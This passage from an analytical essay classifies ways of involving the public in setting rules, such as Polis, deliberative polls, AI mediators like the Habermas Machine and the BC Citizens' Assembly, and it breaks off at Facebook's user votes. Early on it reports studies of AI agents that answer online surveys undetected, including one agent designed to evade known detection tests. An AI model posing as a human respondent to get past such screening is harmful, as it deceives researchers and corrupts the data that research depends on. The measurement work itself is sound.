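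Mercer found two patterns among bogus respondents that are a particular problem for norm-setting exercises. First, they tend to say yes to everything. Before any screening, 7 percent of the sample answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, many of them about uncommon things, and the trap questions cut that share to 1 percent. When people are asked to agree or disagree with proposed rules, such respondents would make nearly every rule look more popular than it is. Second, they disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly because researchers are looking for such people. If so, a quota for a hard-to-reach group could fill up with people who don't belong to it.

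Screening out bogus respondents helps, but it doesn't make the remaining people typical. Mercer's respondents were weighted to match the census, and their reported votes in the 2024 presidential election were tied, though Donald Trump had just won by about two points. After screening, Kamala Harris led by 3 to 7 points, depending on the method. Mercer attributes this to an overrepresentation of Harris voters among the genuine respondents, which the bogus respondents had masked because most of them claimed to have voted for the winner.

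Automated answers are a newer worry. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent (a language model that can operate a web browser) that completed surveys undetected. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure how common such agents are. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, and kept the five that people almost always passed and agents often failed. They ran the survey on seven online platforms, with between 76 and 205 respondents on each. The share that failed at least one of the five tests was 6 percent on Prolific, 41 percent on MTurk, and between about 9 and 20 percent on the other five platforms, compared with 2.4 percent among the people tested in person.

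Prolific's own study found much lower figures. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the company's detection tool flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, and about 16 percent of 400 from MTurk. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine its tool. The gap may also come from what the two teams counted, since Zhang and colleagues note that some people online fail their tests by pasting text or looking up answers. Both teams found MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, much worse than the rest. The platform's name therefore belongs on the recording sheet, because "an online panel" is too vague.

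The threat may be smaller than Westwood's demonstration suggests. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is far easier than keeping up a credible account on a panel that checks identities and devices over time. One of them works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal rejected their letter, but a finding by Zhang and colleagues also suggests a smaller threat. An agent whose designer knew all their tests in advance escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 per survey, for a payment of $1. The high cost of running a model protects surveys for now, but it may not last.

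Neither team's figures cover people who answer for themselves with a chatbot's help, which is probably more common. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that a third of online survey takers said they had used tools such as ChatGPT to answer questions. An exercise on how chatbots should behave could therefore end up collecting chatbots' suggestions. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, respondents who failed the tests rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical (2.47 on average) than those who passed (1.04). Without the respondents who failed, the MTurk average fell from 2.33 to 1.22 and was no longer significantly different from the average among people tested in person. Organizers can run the same check and report results with and without the suspect answers.

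Some researchers use a language model to predict what the public would say instead of asking people. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) describes such stand-ins as proxies for participation. On the cube, a stage like this belongs with expert administrators, because the only people involved are the staff who chose the model and wrote the instructions.

### Which public, when a model serves many countries

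The eight methods do not specify which population the participants come from. That population is fairly clear for a city's tram line, but for a chatbot used in many countries it could be the citizens of one state, the users, or everyone the chatbot affects.

The citizens of one state are the easiest to reach, since there is usually a list of them or their addresses, and their government can enforce what they decide. Frazier's proposed council of randomly selected Americans makes sense on this basis, because it would attach conditions to American federal contracts. But the model's users in Kenya or Brazil would get the same constitution without a say in it. In a note to his 2006 article, Fung uses "citizen" more broadly than the legal sense, for anyone with the standing to have a voice in decisions that bind or affect them, including undocumented immigrants whose children attend a public school.

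A company could easily choose participants by drawing user accounts by lot, but this would leave out people who are affected by the model without using it, such as a job applicant whose résumé an employer screens with it. Delgado and colleagues show that the choice of participants often depends on the organizers' training. User-centered designers consult the people who will use a product. Participatory designers look for the people a design will affect, often focusing on marginalized groups. Theorists of deliberation want a random sample of the whole population.

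The case for including everyone affected rests on an idea that Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace to a maxim in the law code of the emperor Justinian. Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, states it more precisely, arguing that a person should be able to influence an organization if, and only if, the organization makes decisions that "regularly or deeply affect" that person's important interests. The principle covers companies as well as governments, and Fung names customers among the people a multinational company regularly affects. The philosopher Robert Nozick had ridiculed the general idea by asking whether four men who propose to the same woman should get a vote on whom she marries. Fung avoids this objection by applying the principle only to organizations, not to private choices. Not everyone needs a vote, because Fung also counts indirect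 influence, such as through a delegate.

The political theorist Robert Goodin objects that the principle of including everyone a decision affects is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on its outcome, which depends on who takes part in making it. He proposes including everyone the decision could possibly affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

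Fung accepts that the membership depends on the decisions, but denies that this makes the principle incoherent. He treats the principle as a rule for correcting the membership over time. If two neighboring towns make decisions that don't affect each other, neither town's residents have a claim to take part in the other's decisions. If one town then builds power plants that send toxins over the border, its neighbors gain a claim and should be included. The same would apply to a chatbot designed for one country if people elsewhere came to rely on it for medical advice.

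This seems a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it helps an organizer less. The neighbors are heard only after the trouble has started, and Fung concedes that there will be periods when organizations fall short of the principle. A developer that releases several models a year may always be in such a period. Someone also has to decide whose interests count as important, and in a norm-setting exercise that is normally the sponsor.

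There is also no list of the people a model affects, so an exercise that aims to include them will usually rely on panels in several countries, which may miss parts of the population. *Lottery or Triage?*, a survey about scarce medical treatment, used quotas to match the population in every country except India and Uganda, where its respondents came mainly from cities. The recording sheet should therefore list the population actually reached next to the position, as in "random selection (US adults)" or "open, targeted (panel members in nine countries, mainly urban in two)".

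## Classifying how participants communicate and decide

The cube's second axis describes how participants communicate and decide. The same thousand people could fill in a questionnaire, argue in small groups for a weekend or vote on a binding proposal without changing their position on the participant axis. Fung observes that many writers on participation have in mind the Athenian assembly, where equals reason together about public problems. He points out that the vast majority of public discussions are nothing like that, and he doubts that all of them should be.

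### The six modes

Fung distinguishes six modes, which run from the least to the most intensive:

1. Listening as a spectator. Participants receive information about a policy and watch politicians, activists and interest groups argue about it. Most of the people at a public hearing do only this.
2. Expressing preferences. Participants tell officials and the rest of the audience what they want, for example by lining up at the microphone. Nothing in the process asks them to reconsider.
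3. Developing preferences. Participants learn about an issue, weigh several options and may change their minds. Organizers give them briefing materials and usually have them talk in small groups.
4. Aggregating and bargaining. Participants already know what they want, and the process combines their wishes into a collective choice by counting votes or striking deals. The more powerful participants often get more of what they want.
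5. Deliberating and negotiating. Participants exchange reasons and experiences to work out what they want, individually and as a group, and they try to agree. In Chicago's police beat meetings, residents and officers compare strategies against a local crime problem, settle on the most promising ones and write them into a plan.
6. Technical expertise. Planners, regulators, social workers and other professionals decide by applying their training.

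Aggregation and deliberation are easy to confuse because both can end in a vote. In deliberation, according to Fung, participants exchange views before making any choice and aim for an agreement based on reasons and principles, though they often fail to reach one. So a New England town meeting is aggregating if the townspeople took sides weeks ago and the vote only counts the sides. Under the same rules, it would be deliberating if people came to work out a common position and voted on whatever they still disagreed about.

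### Talking and deciding on one axis

Fung ranks modes of communication and decision by intensity, which is how much a process requires of the people in it. The most intensive mode usually involves no citizens, because a regulator has trained for years and works on the problem full time, which is more than any organizer could ask of a volunteer. The axis therefore doesn't measure how much the public discusses or decides. For example, a government that hands a decision from a citizens' jury to its regulators moves the decision up the axis.

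The axis also combines ways of communicating (listening, expressing preferences and developing preferences) with ways of deciding (aggregation, deliberation and expertise). A process can involve both, or plenty of communication and no decision. Using a single axis implies that any process that includes a decision is more intensive than any process with only communication, which is often false. A binding online vote that takes a participant five minutes counts as aggregation, so it ranks above a deliberative poll, which takes many hours of reading and discussion but stops at developing preferences.

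The solution is to record two codes for each stage, one for communication and one for the joint decision, if there is one. Fung's own examples then look like this:

| Process | Communication | Joint decision |
|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | Listening, with a few expressing preferences | None |
| Study Circles (small discussion groups that officials in an Idaho town used on matters such as school funding) | Developing preferences | None |
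| Town meeting on an issue that has already divided the town | Expressing preferences | Aggregation |
| Chicago beat meeting | Developing preferences | Deliberation |
| Public agency | Among officials only | Technical expertise |

The evidence for the communication code is the agenda or the platform's rules, which show whether participants have time to read and discuss and a chance to revise an earlier answer. The code should describe the typical participant, since a process with a few eager speakers and a silent audience is mostly listening. It also describes what people are meant to do in the process, which may differ from what happens. Participants can sit through a careful briefing without changing their minds, which only measuring their views before and after will show.

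To assign the decision code, a classifier looks for a rule that turns many individual views into one result, such as a majority vote or a consensus procedure. If the organizers' analysts write the conclusions after the participants leave, that is a separate stage, coded as technical expertise.

### How Polis turns votes into groups

In Polis, unlike in a town meeting, software does much of the combining of participants' views. A conversation starts with a prompt from the organizers. In *Polis*, the developers' own description of the method, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) recommend a broad prompt such as "What problems are you facing?" and advise against yes-or-no questions. The process then has six steps.

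1. Statements. Participants can add their own statements to the organizers' seed statements, with a limit of 140 characters. The screen tells them that they "are not replying directly to other people's statements". Small and colleagues left out reply threads on purpose, to make it harder for one person to take a conversation off topic.
2. Votes. Participants vote on one statement at a time and can stop whenever they like.
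3. The vote matrix. The software makes a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Nobody votes on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who voted fewer than seven times.
4. The map. With 100 statements, each person's opinions are a list of 100 numbers, which nobody can draw. A standard technique called principal components analysis finds the combinations of statements on which people differ most. Polis keeps the top two and uses them as the axes of a map, so people who voted alike end up close together. People with few votes would all land near the center, because most of their row consists of averages, so the software moves them outward by the square root of (all statements / statements they voted on). For somebody who voted on 25 of 100 statements,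 the distance doubles.
5. Groups. The software divides the points on the map into clusters. It tries two, three, four and five clusters and chooses the number that makes people most similar to their own group and most different from the others. To keep the picture from flickering, a new number has to come out best four times in a row before the software adopts it.
6. Typical and shared statements. For each group, the software lists the statements that distinguish its members from everybody else. It also gives each statement a score for agreement across all the groups.

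Small and colleagues show the result with the 2015 consultation on Uber in Taiwan. Close to 2,000 people took part, but only about 100 wrote anything. Moderation and removing people who had cast few votes left 98 statements and 1,238 participants. The participants formed two groups, one for Uber and one against. The groups disagreed about whether taxi drivers had bad manners, but agreed that the taxi service could improve and that drivers should carry liability insurance. The map's main axis captured 22 percent of the variation in the votes and the other axis 6.2 percent, so the map left out more than 70 percent.

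#### Which statements people see

The order of the statements is random but not evenly so. In the 2021 version of the software, the chance that a statement comes up next is proportional to this quantity:

[ P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5)) ]²

P(agree) and P(pass) are the estimated shares of people who agree with the statement or pass on it, E measures how much the statement helps to locate people on the map, and N is the number of votes it has so far. The last factor is 9 for a statement with no votes, falls to 2 after fifteen votes, and then approaches 1, which gives new statements a chance to be seen.

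The weighting saves participants time, but it also affects what can be learned from the vote. Suppose the first five voters all agree with one statement and disagree with another, and the statements are otherwise equal. The software estimates agreement at 6/7 for the first and 1/7 for the second, and because it squares the product, the popular statement is 36 times as likely to come up next. An unpopular idea may therefore collect few votes before the round ends. Timing also matters, since anyone who votes on the first day and never returns will miss every statement written later.

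Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied the complete voting records of 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. He found that participants had access to less than half of the statements, and that the groups in the exported data cannot be reproduced from the votes. The software starts each new calculation from the previous one, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which the votes came in. Polis also never reports fewer than two groups or more than five. It will therefore divide even like-minded people into two groups, so a report that "participants fell into two groups" is weak evidence of a real division. Gelauff recommends that organizers run their own analysis after voting closes.

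### The score for agreement across groups

For each group, Small and colleagues estimate the chance that a member agrees with a statement as

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

where the votes include passes. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing extreme estimates. With no votes at all, the estimate is 1/2, and if three people vote and all agree, it is 4/5, not 1. The score for the statement is the product of these estimates over all the groups.

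Take two invented statements and two groups, A with 100 voters and B with 50:

| | Agrees in A | Agrees in B | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 80 of 100 | 30 of 50 | 73 percent | (81/102) × (31/52) ≈ 0.47 |
| Statement 2 | 95 of 100 | 10 of 50 | 70 percent | (96/102) × (11/52) ≈ 0.20 |

The statements are three points apart in a simple count, but the score for statement 1 is more than twice as high. Most people in both groups agree with statement 1, while four-fifths of group B do not agree with statement 2. The two measures can also rank the statements differently. If 98 people in A and 15 in B agreed with statement 2, it would win a simple count with 75 percent support overall, but its score would be only 0.30.

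To find statements typical of a group, Polis uses the same estimates but divides the group's estimate by the estimate for everybody else. Members of A are about 4.4 times as likely as others to agree with statement 2, but only 1.3 times as likely to agree with statement 1. Polis would therefore present statement 2 as an opinion that sets group A apart.

Small and colleagues intended the score to protect minorities from a majority that could outvote them. Each group counts equally whatever its size, so the 50 people in group B have as much influence as the 100 in group A. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) classes the score as a form of bridging-based ranking, a family of methods that favor posts approved by people who usually disagree.

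The scoring protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements to form a cluster. The scores also depend on the number of groups. A statement with about 80 percent support in every group scores about 0.64 when there are two groups and about 0.33 when there are five. Scores from conversations with different numbers of groups are therefore not comparable, and a cutoff such as "every statement above 0.5" would be much stricter with five groups than with two.

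The formula is also only one way to choose statements that represent a crowd. Gelauff describes a randomized trial in which a researcher named Venkat showed a nationally representative sample of people summaries made by Polis and two other algorithms. Participants felt better represented by the summary from one of the other algorithms, which came from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting.

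### Where a Polis round falls

Participants in a Polis round read statements and vote on them, or write new ones. They don't have to give reasons and can't reply to each other, so their communication is coded as "expressing preferences", like speaking at the microphone in a public hearing, except that everybody gets a turn. The software then combines the votes by a fixed formula into a ranked list of what the participants have in common, which is coded as "aggregation". Participants don't bargain, because they have nothing to trade.

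The aggregation code is the more doubtful of the two. Fung uses the term for a process that combines preferences into a choice, and a ranked list becomes a choice only if someone decides how much of it counts. A round whose organizers promise to adopt the top ten statements clearly aggregates. If they only want a map of opinion, the decision code should be "none". Most norm-setting exercises fall between these cases, because the organizers use some judgment to choose from the list afterwards. The recording sheet can then say "aggregation (organizers chose the cutoff)".

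Some people would put Polis higher on the communication axis, as developing preferences. Small and colleagues describe it as a way to scale up deliberation. Participants read dozens of other people's statements, some of which will be new to them, and may write a statement that improves on one they have just rejected. Organizers can also display the map during the vote, so people see which opinions they share with the other side. Small and colleagues hoped this would help move deadlocked issues.

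This is plausible, but nobody seems to have shown that it happens. Small and colleagues reported that no study had examined how the display affects people's behavior. The vote matrix holds one value for each person and statement, so it cannot show whether someone changed their mind. A short statement usually has no room for the reasons behind it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on a different approach, likewise argues that people who vote on separate statements in Polis and similar tools may never engage with the reasoning behind other views. Until somebody surveys participants before and after a round, "expressing preferences" seems the safer code.

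Organizers who want discussion usually add it as another stage. In Austria's national climate assembly of 2022, the members met over six weekends, while more than 5,000 people took part in five Polis conversations that fed into the meetings. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a vTaiwan consultation on AI regulation in which Polis found five opinion groups. The organizers took the most divisive statements to a meeting and asked people to rate them on a five-point scale. Moderators then invited participants from different opinion groups to explain their views, and everybody rated the statements again. The meeting belongs in its own row on the recording sheet, with "developing preferences" as its communication code. Some people at the meeting had not voted online, so the change between the two ratings does not show how the Polis voters would have responded to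 the same discussion.

### The deliberative poll

Fishkin and his colleagues designed the deliberative poll to show what the public would think if people had time and good information, so it measures opinions before and after a period of learning. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works on an online platform at Stanford University.

1. Sampling. Professional polling firms recruit people to represent the population and pay them for their time. The organizers then assign each person at random either to take part or to join a control group.
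2. The first survey. Everybody answers the same questions before seeing any material. In the polls that Goyal and colleagues studied, people rated proposals from 0 to 10 or chose "no opinion".
3. The briefing. Participants receive a balanced summary of the arguments for and against each proposal. An agenda typically has three to six proposals.
4. Small groups. The organizers divide participants at random into rooms of about 5 to 12 people. An automated moderator runs a queue of speakers, each of whom may talk for up to 45 seconds at a time.
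5. Expert panels. Each room drafts questions and ranks them, and a panel of experts answers questions in a session for all the participants.
6. The second survey. Participants answer the original questions again, privately.
7. The comparison. The control group also answers both surveys, without any briefing or discussion. People often answer differently the second time just because they have thought about the questions, and the control group shows how large this effect is.

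Fung classifies the deliberative poll as a way of developing preferences. The design closely fits his description of that category because participants get information and arguments, hear from people unlike themselves, and have a formal opportunity to change their answers.

Goyal and colleagues give evidence that people use this opportunity. Most earlier studies asked whether discussion brings opinions closer together or drives them apart, but a group can converge without anyone reconsidering much. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8 before a discussion. If they then rate it 4, 5, 6 and 7, respectively, their ratings are closer together but still in the same order. If they instead rate it 6, 4, 7 and 5, the ratings are just as close together, but the person who liked the proposal least now likes it more than two of the others do.

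Kendall's rank correlation distinguishes these cases. Leaving ties aside, it is the share of pairs of people who kept their order minus the share who swapped. It is 1 in the case of drift and 0 in the other case, where three of the six pairs kept their order and three swapped. In two large online polls that Stanford ran with Meta in 2022 and 2023, people who had deliberated changed places more than the control group on 97 percent and 93 percent of the questions. The control groups converged consistently, while those who deliberated moved closer together on some issues and further apart on others.

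Changing places doesn't prove that good arguments persuaded people, since confusion would have the same effect. A third poll gives a better idea of the cause. In 2021, 617 people connected with 38 American colleges and universities discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 116 groups, and Goyal and colleagues used a language model to code 6,232 of their statements. Groups tended to move toward the side that received more support in the discussion, and they moved further where people justified their views better. New information made no comparable difference. Members who hadn't spoken on a topic moved too, though slightly less. The poll had no control group, and Goyal and colleagues do not claim that the arguments caused the changes.

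Participants in a deliberative poll don't decide on the proposals together. They make some choices as a group, such as when to move on and which questions to ask the experts, but these are about running the event. They don't have to agree on a recommendation, and nobody drafts a common text, so the result is a set of individual answers.

The organizers do add up these answers and report that, say, 64 percent favor a proposal, which looks like the aggregation in Polis. The difference is fairly small. Polis combines the votes into groups and a ranked list as part of the process, while a poll reports how opinion is distributed on each question and leaves the choice to somebody else. A sponsor could remove the difference by promising in advance to adopt every proposal with more than 60 percent support in the second survey. The poll would then be coded as "developing preferences" and "aggregation".

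The absence of a joint decision also makes the measurement more reliable, because participants who had to agree on a text would be under pressure to go along with the majority in their room. In a private survey, a person who remains unconvinced can say so. The sponsor learns how much support its own proposals have, but gets much less help in writing better ones.

### AI mediators that draft a common statement

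Since at least 2022, researchers have tried using language models to write a text that a group can agree on, which a deliberative poll does not produce. The most thorough test so far is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The system takes a group of about five people through one question in roughly 15 minutes.

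1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. Another model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the drafts that did best.
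3. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and the winner goes back to everybody.
4. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner. The system drafts revised statements that take the critiques into account, and the participants rank those.
5. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one of them, Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators, who were ordinary participants with some training and a cash bonus for statements that the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Its statements were longer (126 words against 105), but it kept its advantage after adjusting for length. About two-thirds of participants preferred the statement revised in response to critiques over the original. To check that people weren't just rewarding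 their own effort, the researchers had other groups rank statements from a system that had received their critiques and from one that hadn't. The statements that used the critiques still did better.

Opinions also converged. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. This gap grew by about eight points on average. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. There was no such increase in agreement in a comparison experiment where 372 people read and rated one another's opinions but got no group statement. Opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the effect may not depend on AI.

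The comparison experiment is also relevant to Polis. Its participants read whole paragraphs in which others gave their reasons, and still didn't converge. This is only weak evidence against the idea that reading other people's statements is enough to change opinions, because Tessler and colleagues measured only convergence, and some participants may have changed their minds in opposite directions.

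#### Placing the Habermas Machine

The communication code is "developing preferences", though the case is weaker than for a deliberative poll. Participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 percent of the rounds and hadn't changed in 60 percent. They had no briefing and no experts, even in the virtual citizens' assembly that Tessler and colleagues held with 200 people selected to resemble the UK population. Over the assembly's three one-hour sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while opinion on Brexit did not change. Participants had learned what a few other people thought, but not necessarily anything about asylum. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't check facts and may write an ill-informed statement if the participants' opinions are ill-informed.

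The decision code could be either aggregation or deliberation. The argument for deliberation is that participants give reasons, object to a draft and see it change in response, which resembles a negotiation over wording. The revisions also gave minority opinions more weight. An analysis of the texts put that weight at 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, while minorities made up 29 percent of the groups on average.

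The argument for aggregation is that participants never speak to one another. The method copies caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each party in private. Participants don't have to answer objections, or even want an agreement, because the software is meant to find one. At the end, the group counts rankings. Aggregation therefore seems the slightly better code, though someone who cared most about whether objections reach the final text could reasonably choose deliberation.

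The drafting needs a separate row because no participant does it. Its code is technical expertise, since the staff who built and trained the models are responsible for it. This matters because the software determines much of the result before the participants vote. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that the simulated election, which can choose from up to 32 drafts, did most to produce statements that people endorsed. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object that nobody can inspect or reliably repeat a choice made inside a language model, so people on the losing side have little reason to accept it. The objection applies to the drafting and the predicted votes, but not to the participants' own rankings, which anybody could recount.

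Lazar and Manuali also suspect that a statement could win broad approval by being too vague to disagree with. There is some evidence against this in groups of five, where outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones. That finding may not hold in larger groups, since the essay on AI mediation concedes that a system optimized for endorsement by thousands of people might produce short, bland statements.

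*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's more basic criticism that the system aims at the wrong thing. Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be organized to produce consensus. Fung's description is compatible with this, since he says deliberative procedures also clarify the disagreements that persist. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can report a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. Readers can easily check whether a particular statement reports a range of opinions.

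#### Other uses of language models

Lazar and Manuali sort these experiments by whether the language model summarizes what people said, combines their opinions, represents them or runs the discussion. The cube's codes depend instead on what the participants themselves do. In Democratic Fine-Tuning, for example, each person talks alone with a chatbot, which asks about the values at stake in a question and reduces the conversation to a few values. Participants express preferences, and may also develop them if the questions make them think. Fung says that people who develop their preferences "usually" discuss the issues with one another, so that code can still apply to people who talk only to a chatbot.

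*Habermolt* (2026) goes furthest, letting AI representatives deliberate in people's place. It points out that a mediator such as the Habermas Machine saves work for the organizers but not for the participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The second axis describes what human participants do, and here they have only told a machine what they think, so their code is "expressing preferences", however lively the exchange among the representatives. Lazar and Manuali object that such systems treat people's preferences as fixed and deprive them of the chance to change their minds by engaging with somebody who disagrees. That is also the best reason not to record "deliberation" when only the software has deliberated.

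## Classifying how much authority participants hold

The third axis of the cube is authority, the link between what participants conclude and what someone does about it. A citizens' jury has the same position on the other two axes whether its sponsor has promised to adopt the verdict or only to read it. Many participants care most about authority. It is also easy to overstate, since almost any sponsor can claim to be giving people a say.

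### The five levels

Fung distinguishes five levels, starting with the least authority:

1. Individual education. Participants have little or no expectation of influencing policy. They come to learn something, or because they feel that a good citizen should. Fung thinks that many participatory events, and perhaps most, are of this kind.
2. Communicative influence. Participants affect officials indirectly, by changing or mobilizing public opinion. Fung's example is the 9/11 Commission, which the US Congress set up to make recommendations to lawmakers after the attacks of 2001. He argues that its influence came mainly from the enormous public interest in its final report.
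3. Advice and consultation. Officials keep their power to decide but commit themselves to receiving what participants have to say. This is the stated purpose of most public hearings.
4. Cogoverning partnership. Citizens join officials in making plans and policies. Each public school in Chicago has a Local School Council, on which parents and community members govern the school together with its principal and teachers.
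5. Direct authority. What the participants decide becomes policy, as at a New England town meeting. Neighborhood councils in some US cities also have this kind of authority over zoning or over money for local projects.

Fung's remark that a higher level is not necessarily more desirable is especially important here, because the list looks like a ranking from worst to best.

### Questions that separate the levels

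Four questions are usually enough to determine how much authority participants hold. The answers should come from documents written before the process began, such as a statute, the terms of reference or the invitation to participants.

One way to classify participants' authority is by what the sponsor committed to beforehand. A sponsor that says "We want to hear from you" promises only to listen. One that says "We will publish the results and consider them" promises to take advice, and one that says "we will adopt the winning proposal" promises direct authority. It also matters how hard the promise would be to break. Ovadya and colleagues ask whether a sponsor has committed itself internally, privately or publicly, and separately whether it can bind itself technically and legally. A company that announces a promise in a blog post has made a public commitment, but it may be risking only its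 reputation.

*Who may overrule the result?* If the sponsor can overrule it for any reason, the participants are giving advice. The question is about the sponsor's own power, since nearly every body is subject to some higher law. A town meeting, for example, can't vote to ignore the state constitution.

A sponsor that must give reasons for overruling participants still makes the decision, so the process stays at the advice level. The duty to give reasons does make advice harder to ignore, so the recording sheet should mention it.

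Participants' authority depends partly on what happens if the sponsor does nothing. An ordinary consultation has no effect unless the sponsor acts on it. In some other processes, the result takes effect unless the sponsor stops it, which a busy or divided management may never get around to doing.

| Level | What the sponsor promises | Who can overrule the result | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
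| Individual education | To hold the event | There is usually no result | Nothing changes |
| Communicative influence | At most, to let the result become public | Officials can ignore it | Nothing changes unless public opinion moves them |
| Advice and consultation | To receive the result | The sponsor | Nothing changes |
| Cogoverning partnership | To decide jointly | Only the joint body | Existing policy continues |
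| Direct authority | To carry out the result | Nobody, within the agreed scope | The result takes effect |

Cases at Fung's fourth level, cogoverning, also need a count of each side's votes. Arnstein's Philadelphia committee and New Haven board were both joint bodies, so they belong at this level. But residents had a majority only in New Haven, where they could win any vote by staying united.

### Authority and influence

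Fung introduces this axis as a measure of the impact of participation, and his second level, communicative influence, describes the effect participation has more than any power participants are promised. This makes the 9/11 Commission hard to classify. Congress asked it for recommendations, which is advice, but Fung uses it as an example of communicative influence because of what happened after it reported.

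If a process is coded by its effect, its position can't be known until long after it ends, and it can change if a new government takes up a forgotten report. It is better to use the authority column for the link that existed at the start and a separate influence column for what happened later. The 9/11 Commission would have "advice" in the first column and "strong, through public opinion" in the second. The communicative level remains useful for processes that never had a promise from officials, such as a deliberative poll that a newspaper pays for and prints.

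Influence is also poor evidence of authority, because a sponsor that adopts the participants' conclusions may have been planning to do the same thing anyway. Adoption is stronger evidence if the sponsor had wanted something else.

### A hard case: the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly

In 2004, a citizens' assembly of 160 randomly chosen members and an appointed chair considered how the Canadian province of British Columbia should elect its legislature. Before the 2001 election, the provincial Liberal Party had promised to create such an assembly and to hold a referendum on any change it recommended. The members spent six weekends learning about electoral systems, held 50 public hearings, received 1,603 written submissions and deliberated through the fall (British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, *Making Every Vote Count*, 2004).

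The province elected the candidate with the most votes in each district. The Assembly preferred a single transferable vote, where each district elects several members and voters rank the candidates. If a voter's first choice has no chance of winning, or has more votes than needed to win, the vote moves to the next choice. This brings each party's share of seats closer to its share of votes. Members chose this system over a rival design by 123 to 31, then voted 146 to 7 to recommend it to the province.

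A provincial law, the Electoral Reform Referendum Act, required a referendum at the May 2005 election if the Assembly recommended a new system. Voters answered a question that the Assembly itself had worded. According to Elections BC's *Report of the Chief Electoral Officer* (2006), the result would bind the government only if the proposal won at least 60 percent of the valid votes across the province and a majority in at least 48 of the 79 districts. The proposal won majorities in 77 districts but only 57.69 percent of the votes, so the government was not obliged to introduce the new system. It would have been obliged to if about 39,000 of the 1.7 million valid votes had switched from no to yes.

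#### Why neither "advice" nor "direct authority" fits

The Assembly could be called advisory, since its terms of reference called for a report "recommending" a system and it had no power to change the law. But the government could not shelve its recommendation like ordinary advice, because the referendum would go ahead unless the legislature repealed the Act.

That is a reason to choose direct authority, but the Assembly's vote of 146 to 7 didn't change how anyone was elected. Cogoverning partnership lies between the other two categories but fits worst, because the members never worked out a policy with ministers. They worked independently of the government and then put their proposal to the voters.

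The problem goes away if each decision gets its own row.

| Decision | Who made it | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the thresholds for the referendum | The legislature | Direct |
| Whether to hold a referendum, and on which system | The Assembly | Direct |
| Whether to change the system | The voters | Direct above both thresholds, advice below them |
| Passing the necessary legislation | The government and the legislature | Direct |

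The Assembly had direct authority over the agenda and none over the outcome. An entry such as "direct (over the referendum proposal only)" is accurate and fits on the recording sheet. The last row shows that even a binding result would have needed legislation. The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform reported that the government had promised to introduce this legislation in time for the 2009 election if the voters approved.

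#### The effect of the threshold

The first row of the table was decisive. The province's ordinary referendum law required only a simple majority for a result to bind the government, so 57.69 percent would have been enough under the usual rule. The legislature had unanimously approved the stricter conditions. A supporter could argue that a new electoral system is very hard to undo and so deserves broader consent than an ordinary policy. An opponent could answer that the old system had never had to pass the same test. Either way, the people who set the threshold had a large share of the authority, and a description that mentions only the Assembly and the voters leaves them out.

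Authority and deliberation were also separate in this case. The Assembly's members studied the question for eleven months but could only propose, and voters, who had not been asked to do such work, made the final decision. Elections BC cites a poll in which 53 percent of those who voted no said they did so because they didn't feel knowledgeable. Officials also rejected 46,607 referendum ballots, compared with 11,926 in the election held on the same day, and Elections BC suggests that many voters left the referendum ballot blank. A single placement for the whole process might combine the Assembly's position on the second axis with the voters' position on the third, although no group held both positions.

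### Facebook's user votes, 2009 to 2012

Technology companies rarely offer the public direct authority over their rules. Facebook offered it conditionally between 2009 and 2012, but the condition was never met.

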